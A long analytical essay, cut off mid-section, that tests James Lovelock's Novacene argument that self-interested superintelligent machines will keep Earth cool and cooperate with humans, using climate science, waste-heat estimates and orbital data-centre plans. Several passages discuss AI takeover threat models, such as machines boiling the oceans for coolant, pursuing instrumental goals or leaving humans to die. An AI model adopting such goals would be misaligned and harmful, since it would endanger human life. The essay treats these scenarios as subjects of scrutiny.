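# James Lovelock's claim that superintelligent machines will work with humans to keep Earth habitable

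## What Lovelock claimed and how the argument runs

In his short book *Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence* (2019), the British scientist James Lovelock predicted that machines far more intelligent than people would soon become the leading intelligence on Earth and live at peace with humanity. He argued that machines, like people, need a cool planet, and that the planet stays cool only because it is alive. The machines would therefore want to look after the living things on it, including humans.

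Lovelock (1919–2022) was a chemist and inventor who worked outside any institution for most of his career. He invented the electron capture detector, which measures minute traces of chemicals and was used to show how far ozone-destroying gases had spread through the atmosphere. He became more widely known for the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed in the 1970s with the biologist Lynn Margulis. The whole argument of *Novacene* depends on that hypothesis.

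### Gaia and Daisyworld

Gaia is Lovelock's name for the Earth's life, air, oceans and rocks as a single system that keeps itself fit for life. In *James Lovelock*, a 2019 interview with BBC Science Focus, he said that if the living part dies, the rest of the system dies too and the Earth becomes another dead, rocky planet.

The idea grew out of work for NASA on how to look for life on Mars. The journalist Bryan Appleyard recounts in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that Lovelock compared the two planets' atmospheres, found the Martian one stable and the Earth's unstable, and concluded that life caused the instability. Lovelock also considered the Earth's temperature. The Sun has brightened by about 20 per cent over the past 3.5 billion years. Meehan Crist's review of *Novacene* in the London Review of Books quotes Lovelock's estimate that this should have raised the Earth's surface to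 50°C and sterilised it. He argued that this never happened because plants and ocean algae draw carbon dioxide out of the air and bury much of the carbon, some of it as the tiny shells that make up chalk cliffs. With less of the gas in the air, the planet traps less heat.

Early critics objected that living things could regulate a planet only if they had foresight. Lovelock answered with a computer model called Daisyworld. In *Daisyworld*, a review of the research that followed, Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) write that the model was meant to show that regulation can arise without any planning by the organisms.

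Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, imagined a cloudless planet with two species of plant. Black daisies reflect 25 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, bare ground 50 per cent, and white daisies 75 per cent, so a patch of black daisies is warmer than its surroundings and a patch of white ones is cooler. Both species grow best at 22.5°C and cannot grow below 5°C or above 40°C. Between those limits the growth rate β follows a curve with a single peak:

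β = 1 − 0.003265 (22.5 − T)²

where T is the temperature at the daisies. A species that covers a share α of the planet expands at the rate α(xβ − γ), where x is the share of fertile ground still bare and γ is the death rate, which Watson and Lovelock set at 0.3.

The planet's star then brightens slowly. When the planet is only just warm enough for life, black daisies have the advantage because they are warmer, and as they spread they darken the planet and warm it further. As the star gets brighter, the black daisies start to overheat and white ones replace them. White daisies reflect more light, so the planet absorbs a smaller share of the star's stronger light.

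More surprisingly, the algebra shows that the planet cools slightly as its star gets hotter, so long as both kinds of daisy survive. When both populations are steady, xβ must equal γ for each, so both must be growing at the same rate. The growth curve is symmetrical around 22.5°C and black daisies are warmer than white ones, so black daisies must be as far above 22.5°C as white daisies are below it. With Watson and Lovelock's values, the difference between them is 10 degrees, so black daisies stay at 27.5°C and white daisies at 17.5°C however bright the star is. The planet's temperature is the average of these two figures and 22.5°C for bare ground, weighted by area, so it falls as white daisies replace black ones. Once the star is bright enough to kill even the white daisies, the planet heats up as a lifeless one would.

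Watson and Lovelock also tried to make the mechanism fail by putting white clouds over the black daisies, so that both species cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still held the temperature steady. Daisies grow more slowly when the temperature is above or below their optimum, so whether they warm or cool the planet, they eventually reach a point where more daisies mean slower growth, and the temperature settles.

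They warned that they were not modelling the Earth, and called the step from Daisyworld to the real planet "rather tenuous at this stage". Lovelock was bolder in *Novacene*. He wrote, in a passage that Crist quotes, that if you "scale up this model to include all the flora and fauna of Earth", the result is Gaia. Many scientists have not accepted that claim.

### Cyborgs and the Novacene

Lovelock (2020), *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an article adapted from the book, defines a cyborg as an organism "as self-sufficient as one of us but made of engineered materials", which could be as small as a microbe or as large as a bus. Most people now use the word for a mixture of flesh and machine. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined it in 1960, as a contraction of "cybernetic organism". According to a 2019 profile by Appleyard, Lovelock disliked calling his cyborgs machines because he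 expected them to be products of evolution, as people are. He thought they would form a new kingdom of life, alongside plants and animals, and one of his names for it was "electronic life".

Lovelock expected electronic life to think about 10,000 times faster than humans, roughly the same margin by which he thought humans outpace plants. He pictured these beings as spheres, but only as a guess. When the science writer Corey Powell asked him whether such minds might exist purely inside computers, he agreed that they could take a different form and said he had simply picked one (Powell, 2019, *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*).

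The Novacene is Lovelock's name for the age in which machine intelligence succeeds humans as the leading intelligence on Earth. He thought it had already begun, and his evidence was AlphaGo, a go-playing program built by Google DeepMind, and its successor AlphaZero. AlphaGo learned partly from human input and partly by teaching itself, and in 2015 it beat a professional player. AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned without human input by playing against itself, and within 24 hours it was superhuman at chess, go and the Japanese game shogi. Lovelock was as impressed by how it played as by the result. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the best conventional program, and he inferred that it had something like intuition.

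In *James Lovelock at 100 … from AlphaGo to Novacene*, an extract from the book, Lovelock (2019) credited AlphaZero with autonomy and superhuman ability, and took their arrival together as the sign of the new age. He thought systems that teach themselves would probably lead to systems that improve and copy themselves, correcting each error as soon as they find it. He called this "intentional selection" and expected it to run much faster than Darwin's natural selection. He thought machines were already taking over some design work. No craftsman could make a mobile phone's processing chip by hand, so he argued that such devices already design themselves to a significant extent.

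### From a hot future to a cool one

Lovelock had not always thought that electronic life would want the Earth cool. Five years earlier he had suggested nearly the opposite.

His views on warming had changed considerably by then. In *The Revenge of Gaia* (2006), he forecast that climate change would kill most of humanity within decades. By April 2014, he was calling the book "over the top" in a Scientific American interview, *"Gaia Hypothesis" Originator James Lovelock Reflects on His Career*. He said he had underestimated how slowly the oceans take up heat.

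The interview accompanied a new book, *A Rough Ride to the Future* (2014), in which Lovelock discussed electronic life. According to a review from the time, The Earthbound Report's *A rough ride to the future, by James Lovelock*, he reasoned that a hotter world would favour heat-resistant life, perhaps built on silicon semiconductors. He imagined silicon leaves that turn sunlight into electricity and electronic herbivores that feed on the charge. Even tougher life might be made of graphene or diamond. The reviewer took this to mean that people could "relax" about climate change, provided a few million survived long enough to build the first of the new beings. Ramapo College's *A Rough Ride to the Future, by James Lovelock* adds that wet, carbon-based life has little time left by geological standards, while life without carbon could last far longer.

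By 2019, Lovelock thought heat threatened both humans and machines. He explains part of this change of mind in *Gaia's Fever*, another excerpt from *Novacene*. He had once reasoned that a rise of 2 degrees was hardly worth worrying about, because the Earth came through a warming of about 5 degrees some 55 million years ago and people live contentedly in Singapore, which is more than 12 degrees warmer than the global average. "But I was wrong", he wrote. He changed his mind after thinking about asteroid strikes and giant eruptions, which a cool planet can survive but a warm one might not.

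In 2019 Lovelock still believed that electronic life could in theory withstand perhaps 200°C. But he now added that it could never live at that temperature on a planet covered in ocean, because its surroundings would destroy it long before the planet got that hot. On that view, the toughness of silicon or diamond, on which his 2014 argument relied, would not let the machines survive on Earth at such temperatures.

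The two books also differ on how machines will relate to organic life, though this difference has received less attention. In 2014, according to The Earthbound Report, Lovelock expected the two to merge. In 2019 he told Powell that he saw cyborgs as a separate kingdom, related to humans much as humans are related to plants. It makes sense to ask whether humans and cyborgs will get along only if they are separate.

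Lovelock, then 99, wrote a 55,000-word draft of *Novacene* that baffled his publisher, who passed it to Appleyard, an old friend of Lovelock's. Over three months Appleyard "shortened, clarified and organized the text, added some poetry", and the book came out in July 2019. It has no citations. It also doesn't set out its argument in steps, so readers have to put the argument in order before they can test it. This structure fits Lovelock's view that self-regulating systems can't be explained step by step.

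### The argument in six premises

Drawn from the excerpts and from the interviews Lovelock gave around publication, the argument runs as follows.

1. Electronic life will live on Earth, because it has nowhere better to go. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that he could conceive of no place in the Solar System that would suit the new beings better, and that Mars "certainly wouldn't". He expected them to want to keep things on Earth as they are "for a fair time".

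2. Electronic life cannot survive great heat on this planet. The upper limits for organic and electronic life on Earth are "almost identical and close to 50C", Lovelock wrote, calling this a remarkable chance. Elsewhere in the book he put the limit at 47°C.

3. Such heat is coming, or could come. The Sun is growing steadily brighter, and in several hundred million years its output will be more than the Earth's life can take. A shock could bring the danger much closer. If an asteroid or a super-volcano struck a planet that was already warm, Lovelock argued, it might cripple the organisms that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The end of that road is a runaway greenhouse: warming that feeds on itself as the oceans evaporate and the water vapour traps more heat, until the oceans are gone.

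4. Organic life is needed to prevent it. The cyborgs will realise, in the book's words, that "the available mechanism for achieving this is organic life". Appleyard's profile has the same claim in a stronger form: silicon life could not maintain Gaia alone. As an illustration Appleyard gives Lovelock's comparison of a slate roof on a hot day with a conifer beside it, which cools itself by evaporating water.

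5. Humans are part of what is needed. The new beings will need "us and the whole organic world" to go on regulating the climate, Lovelock wrote. He said less about what people in particular would contribute. To BBC Science Focus he described the human function as "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", and to Appleyard he said that people would be "maintained, tolerated because of the useful things we do".

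6. The machines will see all this and cooperate. Self-interest will leave them "obliged to join us" in the work of cooling the Earth, Lovelock wrote. He told Powell that they would soon find working with people "in a benevolent way" to be much better than a war.

The first three premises give electronic life a reason to want the Earth cool. The fourth makes that a reason to preserve organic life, and the fifth extends the protection to people. These five premises concern what the machines need, and only the sixth concerns what they will do. The premises can fail separately. If the fifth were false and the rest true, the machines would have good reason to protect forests and plankton but, on this argument, no reason to protect humans.

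### "Gaia will keep the peace"

Lovelock concluded that people and machines will not fight the kind of war familiar from science fiction, "because we need each other. Gaia will keep the peace." He put a time limit on this claim. In the sentence just before, he wrote that the new beings will need organic life "initially at least", and the extract with the passage on AlphaZero has "for a while at least". He foresaw collaboration in the short term, thought nobody could guess or dictate what would come later, and expected that organic life would probably die out in the end.

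Lovelock wrote that collaborating with cyborgs would mean humans losing their place as the most intelligent creatures on Earth. Humans would go on living in human societies, and the cyborgs might enjoy them as people enjoy flowers and pets. He thought cyborg scientists might well exhibit live humans, much as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants.

Springer Nature Communities' *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene* contrasts this outlook with the warnings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Lovelock expected the cyborgs to be free of human rules, and he did not rely on their being kind. He wrote that they will want to keep humans as collaborators, "Not because of our imposed rules, but because of their own self-interest". Many who share his optimism hope instead that designers will give advanced AI good values, or rules that it cannot break.

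AI safety researchers would call a cool Earth an instrumental goal for Lovelock's cyborgs, meaning something they want only because it helps them get whatever else they want. A cyborg that cared only about mathematics would still need a planet it could survive on. If Lovelock was right, peace between humans and machines depends on facts about heat, oceans and living things rather than on anyone's skill in shaping what the machines value, and it lasts only as long as that need does.

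## Would electronic life need a cool Earth?

According to Lovelock's first three premises, electronic life will be on Earth and under threat from heat that it could not survive. The limit he gave, 47°C to 50°C, is far above the present surface average of about 15°C.

### Where the 47°C limit comes from

Lovelock had two different reasons for this limit. One was that heat damages living cells. During their war work in the 1940s, he and his colleague Owen Lidwell had to find the temperature at which heat irreparably damages skin. Lovelock recalls that this would have meant burning anaesthetised rabbits, which he found repellent, so the two men burned themselves instead. A copper rod one centimetre across caused a first-degree burn in a minute at 50°C and in a second at 60°C. Below 50°C, five minutes of contact caused no burn. He regarded skin cells as typical of most life, though he acknowledged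 that a few specialised microbes live and grow very slowly at up to about 120°C.

The other reason is the runaway greenhouse effect, which Lovelock argued would begin if the ocean surface ever reached the 40s Celsius. Before becoming like Venus, Earth would probably pass through a stage when the air at ground level was supercritical steam, which is between a gas and a liquid and dissolves rock. Lovelock wrote that past 47°C "even silicon-based intelligence would face an impossible environment".

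Only runaway heating threatens machines, but the 47°C threshold seems to come from the limits of living cells. *Gaia's Fever* introduces 47°C as a figure from the weather charts of the hot summer of 2018, close to the most that people can bear, and gives no calculation showing that runaway heating starts there. The near-match between organic and electronic limits that struck Lovelock is less remarkable if he found the limit for organic life and applied it to electronic life.

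Machines can tolerate far more heat than people. Manufacturers typically rate consumer chips for surroundings of up to about 70°C, industrial chips for 85°C and military ones for 125°C. NASA engineers ran silicon carbide circuits for three weeks in a chamber that reproduced the surface of Venus, at about 460°C and more than 90 times the pressure of the Earth's air.

Machines have some reason to prefer the cold. A chip can shed its heat only into cooler surroundings, and the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information (the Landauer limit) rises in proportion to absolute temperature. Warming from 15°C to 47°C would raise that minimum by 11 per cent. But the same reasoning makes −50°C better than 15°C, so the preference doesn't stop at a temperature that suits people. According to *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, Powell's account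 of Lovelock's book for NBC News, cyborgs need neither oxygen nor water, so a frozen planet might suit them well.

### What sets off a runaway greenhouse

If the hardware can stand 47°C, the second premise depends on the runaway greenhouse effect, which Leconte, Forget and colleagues explain in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013). The Earth loses heat as infrared radiation, and a warmer planet normally radiates more, which steadies its temperature. But warming also adds water vapour to the air, and water vapour blocks infrared. Once the air is moist enough to block every infrared wavelength, only the upper atmosphere radiates to space, and the planet cannot emit more than about 282 watts per square metre (W/m²), however hot the ground gets. If it absorbs more sunlight than this, it keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated.

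The Earth is some way from that point. It receives a global average of about 341 W/m² of sunlight and absorbs roughly 240. Leconte and colleagues increased the sunlight in a three-dimensional climate model and found that the climate could still stabilise until the average reached about 375 W/m², 10 per cent more than today. Earlier one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of saturated air, had put the threshold lower. In the three-dimensional model, dry air sinking over the subtropics let extra heat escape, which more than offset the additional warming from clouds.

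A runaway depends on the balance between the energy a planet absorbs and the energy it can lose, so no single temperature marks its start. In the same simulations, land surfaces could reach around 100°C while the climate as a whole was still stable. *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (2023), which follows the process past its starting point, notes that both the sunlight and the average surface temperature at the threshold depend on how the simulation is set up. Lovelock's 47°C could be roughly right for some versions of the Earth, but it doesn't apply to all of them.

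Leconte and colleagues increased the sunlight, whereas Lovelock was mostly worried about carbon dioxide, so their result doesn't directly rule out the route to overheating that he feared. Lovelock himself called it "very unlikely" that the whole surface would get anywhere near 47°C in the imaginable future, though he suggested that an average of perhaps 30°C might be a tipping point, and added that "we just do not know".

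Lovelock was right about the consequences. Evaporating all the oceans would create an atmosphere of water vapour with a surface pressure of 273 bar, around 270 times today's air pressure, and the ground would heat up until it glowed. No known electronics would survive that for long. But if the planet absorbed 10 W/m² more than it could lose, evaporating the oceans would take about 20,000 years, so fast-thinking machines would have plenty of warning.

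### The Sun's timetable

The Sun brightens by about 0.9 per cent every 100 million years, and will be about 10 per cent brighter in 1.1 billion years. A simple formula shows how much warming to expect. A planet's temperature settles where the heat it radiates equals the sunlight it absorbs, which gives

T = [S(1 − A)/4σ]^¼

where S is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun (1,361 W/m²), A is the share that the planet reflects (about 0.3) and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. The result is 255 kelvin, or −18°C. The real surface is about 33 degrees warmer, because the formula leaves out the greenhouse effect.

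Before feedbacks, the Earth's temperature depends on the fourth root of sunlight, so 1 per cent more sunlight, roughly what the Sun will add over the next 100 million years, raises it by a quarter of 1 per cent, or about 0.6°C. A 10 per cent increase adds about 6°C by the same formula, but in the three-dimensional model it is enough for the Earth to lose its oceans, because feedbacks, chiefly from water vapour, amplify the warming. Leconte and colleagues conclude that the Earth should not enter a runaway greenhouse for at least a billion years.

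To minds 10,000 times faster than ours, a billion years would feel like ten trillion, about 700 times the age of the universe. Lovelock acknowledged this problem when Powell asked whether the cyborgs would find a way to survive the Sun. He answered that the time remaining would seem to them "an absolute eternity" and that they "may not worry" about something so distant.

This admission is damaging because Lovelock expected machines to need organic life at first and outgrow it later, but the Sun becomes dangerous only long after that. A machine that cared as much about the far future as the present would still want to keep the oceans from boiling, but it could wait several hundred million years to act and would have no reason to keep people alive in the meantime.

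### A shock to a warm planet

Lovelock's nearer danger avoids this problem, because an asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption could happen at any time. He thought that such an event could damage a planet's cooling system, and that an old, warm planet might not recover as a young one could. He also cited a study of craters on the Moon, and concluded from it that an impact is now three times more likely than it was in the time of the dinosaurs.

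The geological record doesn't give this much support. Lovelock himself mentioned a rock about a kilometre across that hit the South Pacific some 2 million years ago and left almost no sign of lasting damage to life. The impact that finished off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago is a better test, since the asteroid was about 10 kilometres across and the Earth was already several degrees warmer than it is now. There was no runaway. Nor was there one after the Permian extinction, 252 million years ago, when by some estimates tropical seas reached about 40°C. (Lovelock attributed that extinction to an asteroid, but most geologists blame huge eruptions in Siberia.)

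Lovelock could fairly reply that the Sun was dimmer then, but it was only about 2 per cent dimmer at the time of the Permian extinction. By the formula above, that makes a difference of a little over 1°C before feedbacks. The Earth is also older now, though not by much. A shock could tip a warm planet into runaway warming, but nothing in the record suggests that the Earth is close to this. Machines capable of the planetary engineering Lovelock expected might also find it easier to deflect an asteroid than to keep the planet cool as a precaution.

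### The machines' own heat

Running a great many machines on Earth could overheat it much more quickly. Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of the computing.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add this heat to the energy balance:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

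Q is the waste heat per square metre, and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. Human energy use is now about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Spread over the globe, that makes Q about 0.04 W/m², compared with 2.7 W/m² from the greenhouse gases people have added.

Growth in energy use is what matters. One per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs is about 1,200 TW, or 60 times present energy use, and adding that much heat would warm the planet about as much as 1 per cent more sunlight. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would reach that level in about 140 years. Less than 80 years later, it would reach 10 per cent of absorbed sunlight, the extra energy that caused a runaway greenhouse effect in Leconte and colleagues' model.

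| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until waste heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years until it equals 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 640 |
| 3% | 140 | 220 |
| 10% | 43 | 67 |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 6 | 9 |

Balbi and Lingam find that growth in energy use of about 1 per cent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Nobody knows whether growth would continue that long, but an economy of machines that build more machines could plausibly grow faster than the human one.

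Solar power on the ground would only delay the problem. Panels are darker than most of what they cover, so they absorb light that the Earth would otherwise reflect. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, panels that reflect 10 per cent of sunlight add at least 22 watts of heat for every 100 watts they collect. At 3 per cent growth, using them would delay the problem by about 50 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the best-known recent case for expecting AI to kill everyone in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their case also involves waste heat. McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day*, a review for the New Zealand Listener, lists ways they think people might die. In one, a superintelligence "boils the oceans dry by using them for coolant". In another, it surrounds the Sun with a Dyson swarm of solar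 collectors and leaves the Earth in darkness. In an interview, The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares says the machines would not need to hate people to kill them. He argues that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people can live only within a very narrow range of conditions. He also uses Lovelock's figure of machines that think 10,000 times faster than people.

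Lovelock has a partial answer to this. Boiling the oceans would fill the air with water vapour and cause the runaway heating that machines on the surface could not survive, so a far-sighted machine would stop well short of it unless it was about to leave Earth. Waste heat therefore supports his third premise better than the Sun or an asteroid does, because it makes dangerous heating possible within a few centuries, and perhaps within decades. It gives much less support to the rest of his argument, because machines whose own industry is heating the planet can reduce that industry or move it elsewhere without the help of forests, plankton or people.

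### Is there nowhere better than Earth?

Lovelock's first premise rested on a comparison with other planets, and his low opinion of Mars seems justified. But computers don't have to be on a planet, and companies plan to put large numbers of them in orbit. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for solar-powered satellites that carry its AI chips, and the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia data-centre chip.

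The plans have since grown much larger. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, a project called Starmind. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) reports that the licence requires all of them to be in place by 2040. Each will be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026) reports that Nvidia unveiled a computing platform for the satellites six days after the decision.

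Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes SpaceX's first design for such a satellite, AI1, which would use 150 kilowatts and radiate its heat into space. Cooling is awkward in a vacuum because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. At 27°C, a flat, two-sided radiator would need about 165 square metres to shed 150 kilowatts, even with no sunlight falling on it. At 127°C it would need only about 50, since radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Machines in orbit therefore have a reason to run hot, almost the opposite of what Lovelock expected.

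Orbital data centres have not yet made machines independent of the Earth. Tech Times calls the economics unproven, and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* says questions remain over technical feasibility. If the million satellites each drew 150 kilowatts, they would use 0.15 TW in total, less than 1 per cent of present human energy use. They would still depend on mines, chip factories and launch sites on the ground.

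In the long run, though, machines would have far more room to grow in space than on Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth, and a further billion-fold if solar collectors in space could capture all the energy available there. Machines that wanted to keep growing would therefore have a strong reason to move most of their computing off Earth. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that they "might eventually find means of moving to somewhere more comfortable", but he seems to have expected this to take a very long time, whereas Starmind's deadline is 14 years away.

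### How much of the need survives

The first premise holds for as long as machines depend on industry on the ground, which could be decades or much longer. Given the other two premises, machines have an interest in avoiding a runaway greenhouse during that time. Their own waste heat is the most likely reason that interest would matter soon.

Machines and people do not have the same temperature limits. By some estimates, a rise of about 12°C in the global average would expose most of the places where people now live to heat and humidity that the human body cannot withstand. The Earth would then average 27°C, and ordinary chips would still work normally. Machines that looked after only themselves could let the planet become too hot for most people long before it was too hot for the machines, or cool it until crops failed.

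## Does cooling the Earth depend on organic life and on people?

Lovelock's fourth premise is that if the machines want to prevent a runaway greenhouse effect, they will need organic life to do it. His fifth is that they will need people too. Plants and plankton do cool the Earth, but the fourth premise also requires that nothing else could do so, which is much harder to show.

### How life cools the planet

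Most of the long-term cooling comes from silicate weathering, a slow reaction that moves carbon dioxide from the air into rock. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) describes the cycle. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain, which reacts with silicate rocks to form calcium and bicarbonate. These wash into the sea, where plankton and other creatures build them into shells of calcium carbonate. The shells sink and the carbon becomes part of the seabed. Eventually the seabed slides into the mantle, where heat and pressure turn the carbonate back into silicate, and volcanoes return the carbon dioxide to the air.

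This cycle acts as a thermostat. When the planet warms, rain weathers rock faster, which removes more carbon dioxide and weakens the greenhouse effect. The adjustment takes about half a million years.

Living things speed up the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Roots release acids, and roots and fungi breathe out carbon dioxide, which keeps its level in the soil about ten times higher than in the air. Plants also hold soil in place. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) reports experiments suggesting that plants make silicate rock weather 2 to 10 times faster than it would without them. At sea, shells, droppings and dead plankton clump together and carry carbon into deep water.

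Lovelock also pointed to evaporation when he compared a conifer with a slate roof. A tree does cool itself this way, but most of the heat stays on the planet because the water vapour releases it when it condenses. The resulting clouds help by reflecting some sunlight. But forests are dark, and reflect roughly 10 per cent of sunlight, compared with about 17 per cent for bare rock. A tree can therefore be cooler than a roof even though a forest absorbs more of the Sun's heat than bare rock would.

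### An Earth without life

On a planet without life, rain would still dissolve rock, and calcium carbonate would still settle out of seawater once enough had built up. In *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) examined whether these processes would be enough to keep the planet habitable. They simulated the core, mantle, crust, ocean and atmosphere together, starting 50 million years after the Earth formed. The simulated planet began with two oceans' worth of water, an atmosphere of nitrogen, carbon dioxide and water vapour, and a Sun about 70 per cent as bright as it is today. They ran the model forward 4.5 billion years and compared the result with 19 measured properties of the pre-industrial Earth, from the acidity of the sea to the size of the inner core.

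Seventeen of the 19 fell within the measurement errors, and the other two, both to do with ocean chemistry, were close. The lifeless Earth ended at 13.7°C, the same temperature as the real one, with almost exactly the same amount of carbon dioxide. Its temperature stayed between about 12°C and 24°C throughout. In this model, the oceans and the mild climate could last without life, contrary to Lovelock's view that if the living part of the Earth died, the rest of the system would die with it.

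The match is less impressive than it looks, because Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues tuned the model to produce it. They adjusted the clouds until the final temperature was right, which left clouds covering 8 per cent of the planet, compared with 67 per cent in reality. They also adjusted the ocean's carbonate chemistry. In laboratories, calcium carbonate forms 100 to 100,000 times more slowly without living things, although metre-thick beds of it crystallised directly on the seabed long before any animal had a shell.

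A more serious problem for the test of Lovelock's premise is that the model uses today's rate of weathering on land, which plants have already raised. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, use this formula for weathering on land:

W/W₀ = (p/p₀)^0.41 × e^((T − T₀)/31)

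W is the rate of weathering, p is the carbon dioxide in the soil and T is the average temperature. Zeros mark pre-industrial values. In the long run, weathering must remove carbon dioxide as fast as volcanoes supply it. If losing all plants halved the rate of weathering, carbon dioxide would build up and the planet would warm until the right-hand side of the equation had doubled. If each doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3°C, and the gas builds up in the soil in step with the air, the planet would settle 5°C or 6°C warmer. If plants speed up weathering tenfold, losing them would add about 18°C.

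A lifeless Earth would therefore average between 20°C and 33°C. That could be disastrous for people, but it is well below the 47°C that Lovelock thought machines could not survive. The upper figure is above the 30°C that he suggested might be a tipping point, but in Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations of the far future, the climate is still stable at 36°C. Losing plants would raise the average to 50°C only if they speed up weathering about a hundredfold. Experiments suggest a smaller effect, but field estimates differ by a factor of nearly 100, and no lifeless land exists to check them against.

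### Does life tend to regulate the climate?

Critics have long argued that Lovelock gave life too much credit for keeping the climate stable. In 1989, the Earth scientist James Kirchner distinguished a weak version of Gaia, in which life has some stabilising effect, from a strong one, in which life is the main stabiliser. He pointed out that purely geophysical models were stable without life. According to Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues, Kirchner also argued that living things often make conditions worse for themselves. Plankton strip the surface ocean of nutrients and leave large areas nearly barren, and people are heating the planet.

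Andrew Watson, who built Daisyworld with Lovelock, also moved away from the strong version later. According to Meehan Crist's review in the London Review of Books, he came to think that complex life could evolve only on a planet whose climate had long been regulated. Anyone able to ask about the Earth's history would therefore find regulation in it, even if most living planets overheat or freeze. If Watson is right, nearly 4 billion years of mild climate are weak evidence that life will keep the Earth cool in future, because the Earth may just have been lucky.

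Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, reply that luck isn't the whole explanation. They simulated ecosystems with about a million possible species. Each species helped or harmed others at random, and was as likely to warm the planet as to cool it. All of them did best at 100 on an arbitrary temperature scale, but the planet's temperature without life was 105. In a thousand runs, the average temperature fell towards 100 as the population grew.

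Individual planets were changing from hot to cool, since a growing share of the survivors had reached 100 or below. If only luck were at work, the average would have improved because badly regulated planets died out, but only about 9 per cent of the runs ended in extinction after 100,000 generations, against 3 per cent on planets that started at 100. Arthur and Nicholson attribute the cooling to repeated collapses. An ecosystem that upsets its own climate soon breaks down, and the next one starts with a larger pool of surviving species, which tends to make it more stable.

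This is a good reply to Watson, but it gives a machine little reason to rely on life. The improvement is an average over many planets, and some of them stay hot. It also comes through mass die-offs, which the machines would have to survive. And even if life tends to cool a planet, other things might be able to cool it too.

### Why the cooling runs out

Removing carbon dioxide can offset a brighter Sun only while some is left to remove. Haqq-Misra and Wolf calculated how low its concentration, in parts per million (ppm), would have to fall to keep the Earth near its present temperature.

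| Years from now | Extra sunlight | Carbon dioxide needed to stay near 15°C | Average temperature if carbon dioxide stays at 400 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 400 ppm | 15°C |
| 500 million | 4.4% | 135 ppm | 23°C |
| 1 billion | 9.1% | 34 ppm | 28°C |
| 1.5 billion | 14.3% | 6 ppm | 36°C |
| 2 billion | 20% | 0.45 ppm | 75°C |

In the last row, only 0.45 ppm is left. Removing it would cool the planet by another 8°C, and the method could then provide no further cooling.

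Plants would struggle to survive long before then, because they need carbon dioxide to grow. In 1982, Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that most plants need at least 150 ppm and had only about 100 million years left. Later researchers noted that some plants, including maize, can survive on 10 ppm or less, and most of their estimates of how long plants could last were close to a billion years.

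Graham and colleagues raised the figure to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years, using recent evidence that weathering responds only weakly to temperature. As the planet warms and carbon dioxide falls, plants grow less and break down less rock, so carbon dioxide falls more slowly and for a time rises. In this scenario the plants die of heat, at up to 65°C, rather than of carbon dioxide starvation. Zhu and colleagues then added seabed weathering to the model and found that it could take about 300 million years off the total, but that more than a billion years remained likely.

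The longer estimate for plant survival weakens Lovelock's argument. Plants last longer because the Earth's thermostat is weaker, so the Earth passes 47°C while they are still alive.

The machines' own waste heat is a danger much nearer than a billion years away. It could reach a tenth of absorbed sunlight within a few centuries, far too soon for weathering to respond. Forests and plankton can take up carbon faster, but offsetting that much heat would mean cutting carbon dioxide to somewhere near the 34 ppm in the table. About 95 per cent of the Earth's vegetation belongs to the group that struggles below 150 ppm, so these plants would starve before they had removed enough carbon.

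### Mirrors and other substitutes

Lovelock knew that machines might cool the Earth without relying on organic life. He told BBC Science Focus that the new beings might "put up reflective mirrors or something like that", and that such projects would be "well within their capability". The Economist's review of the book, *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, describes the cyborgs as preserving organic life and probably using other kinds of geoengineering too. If mirrors can cool the Earth, the machines no longer need life in the sense that the fourth premise requires.

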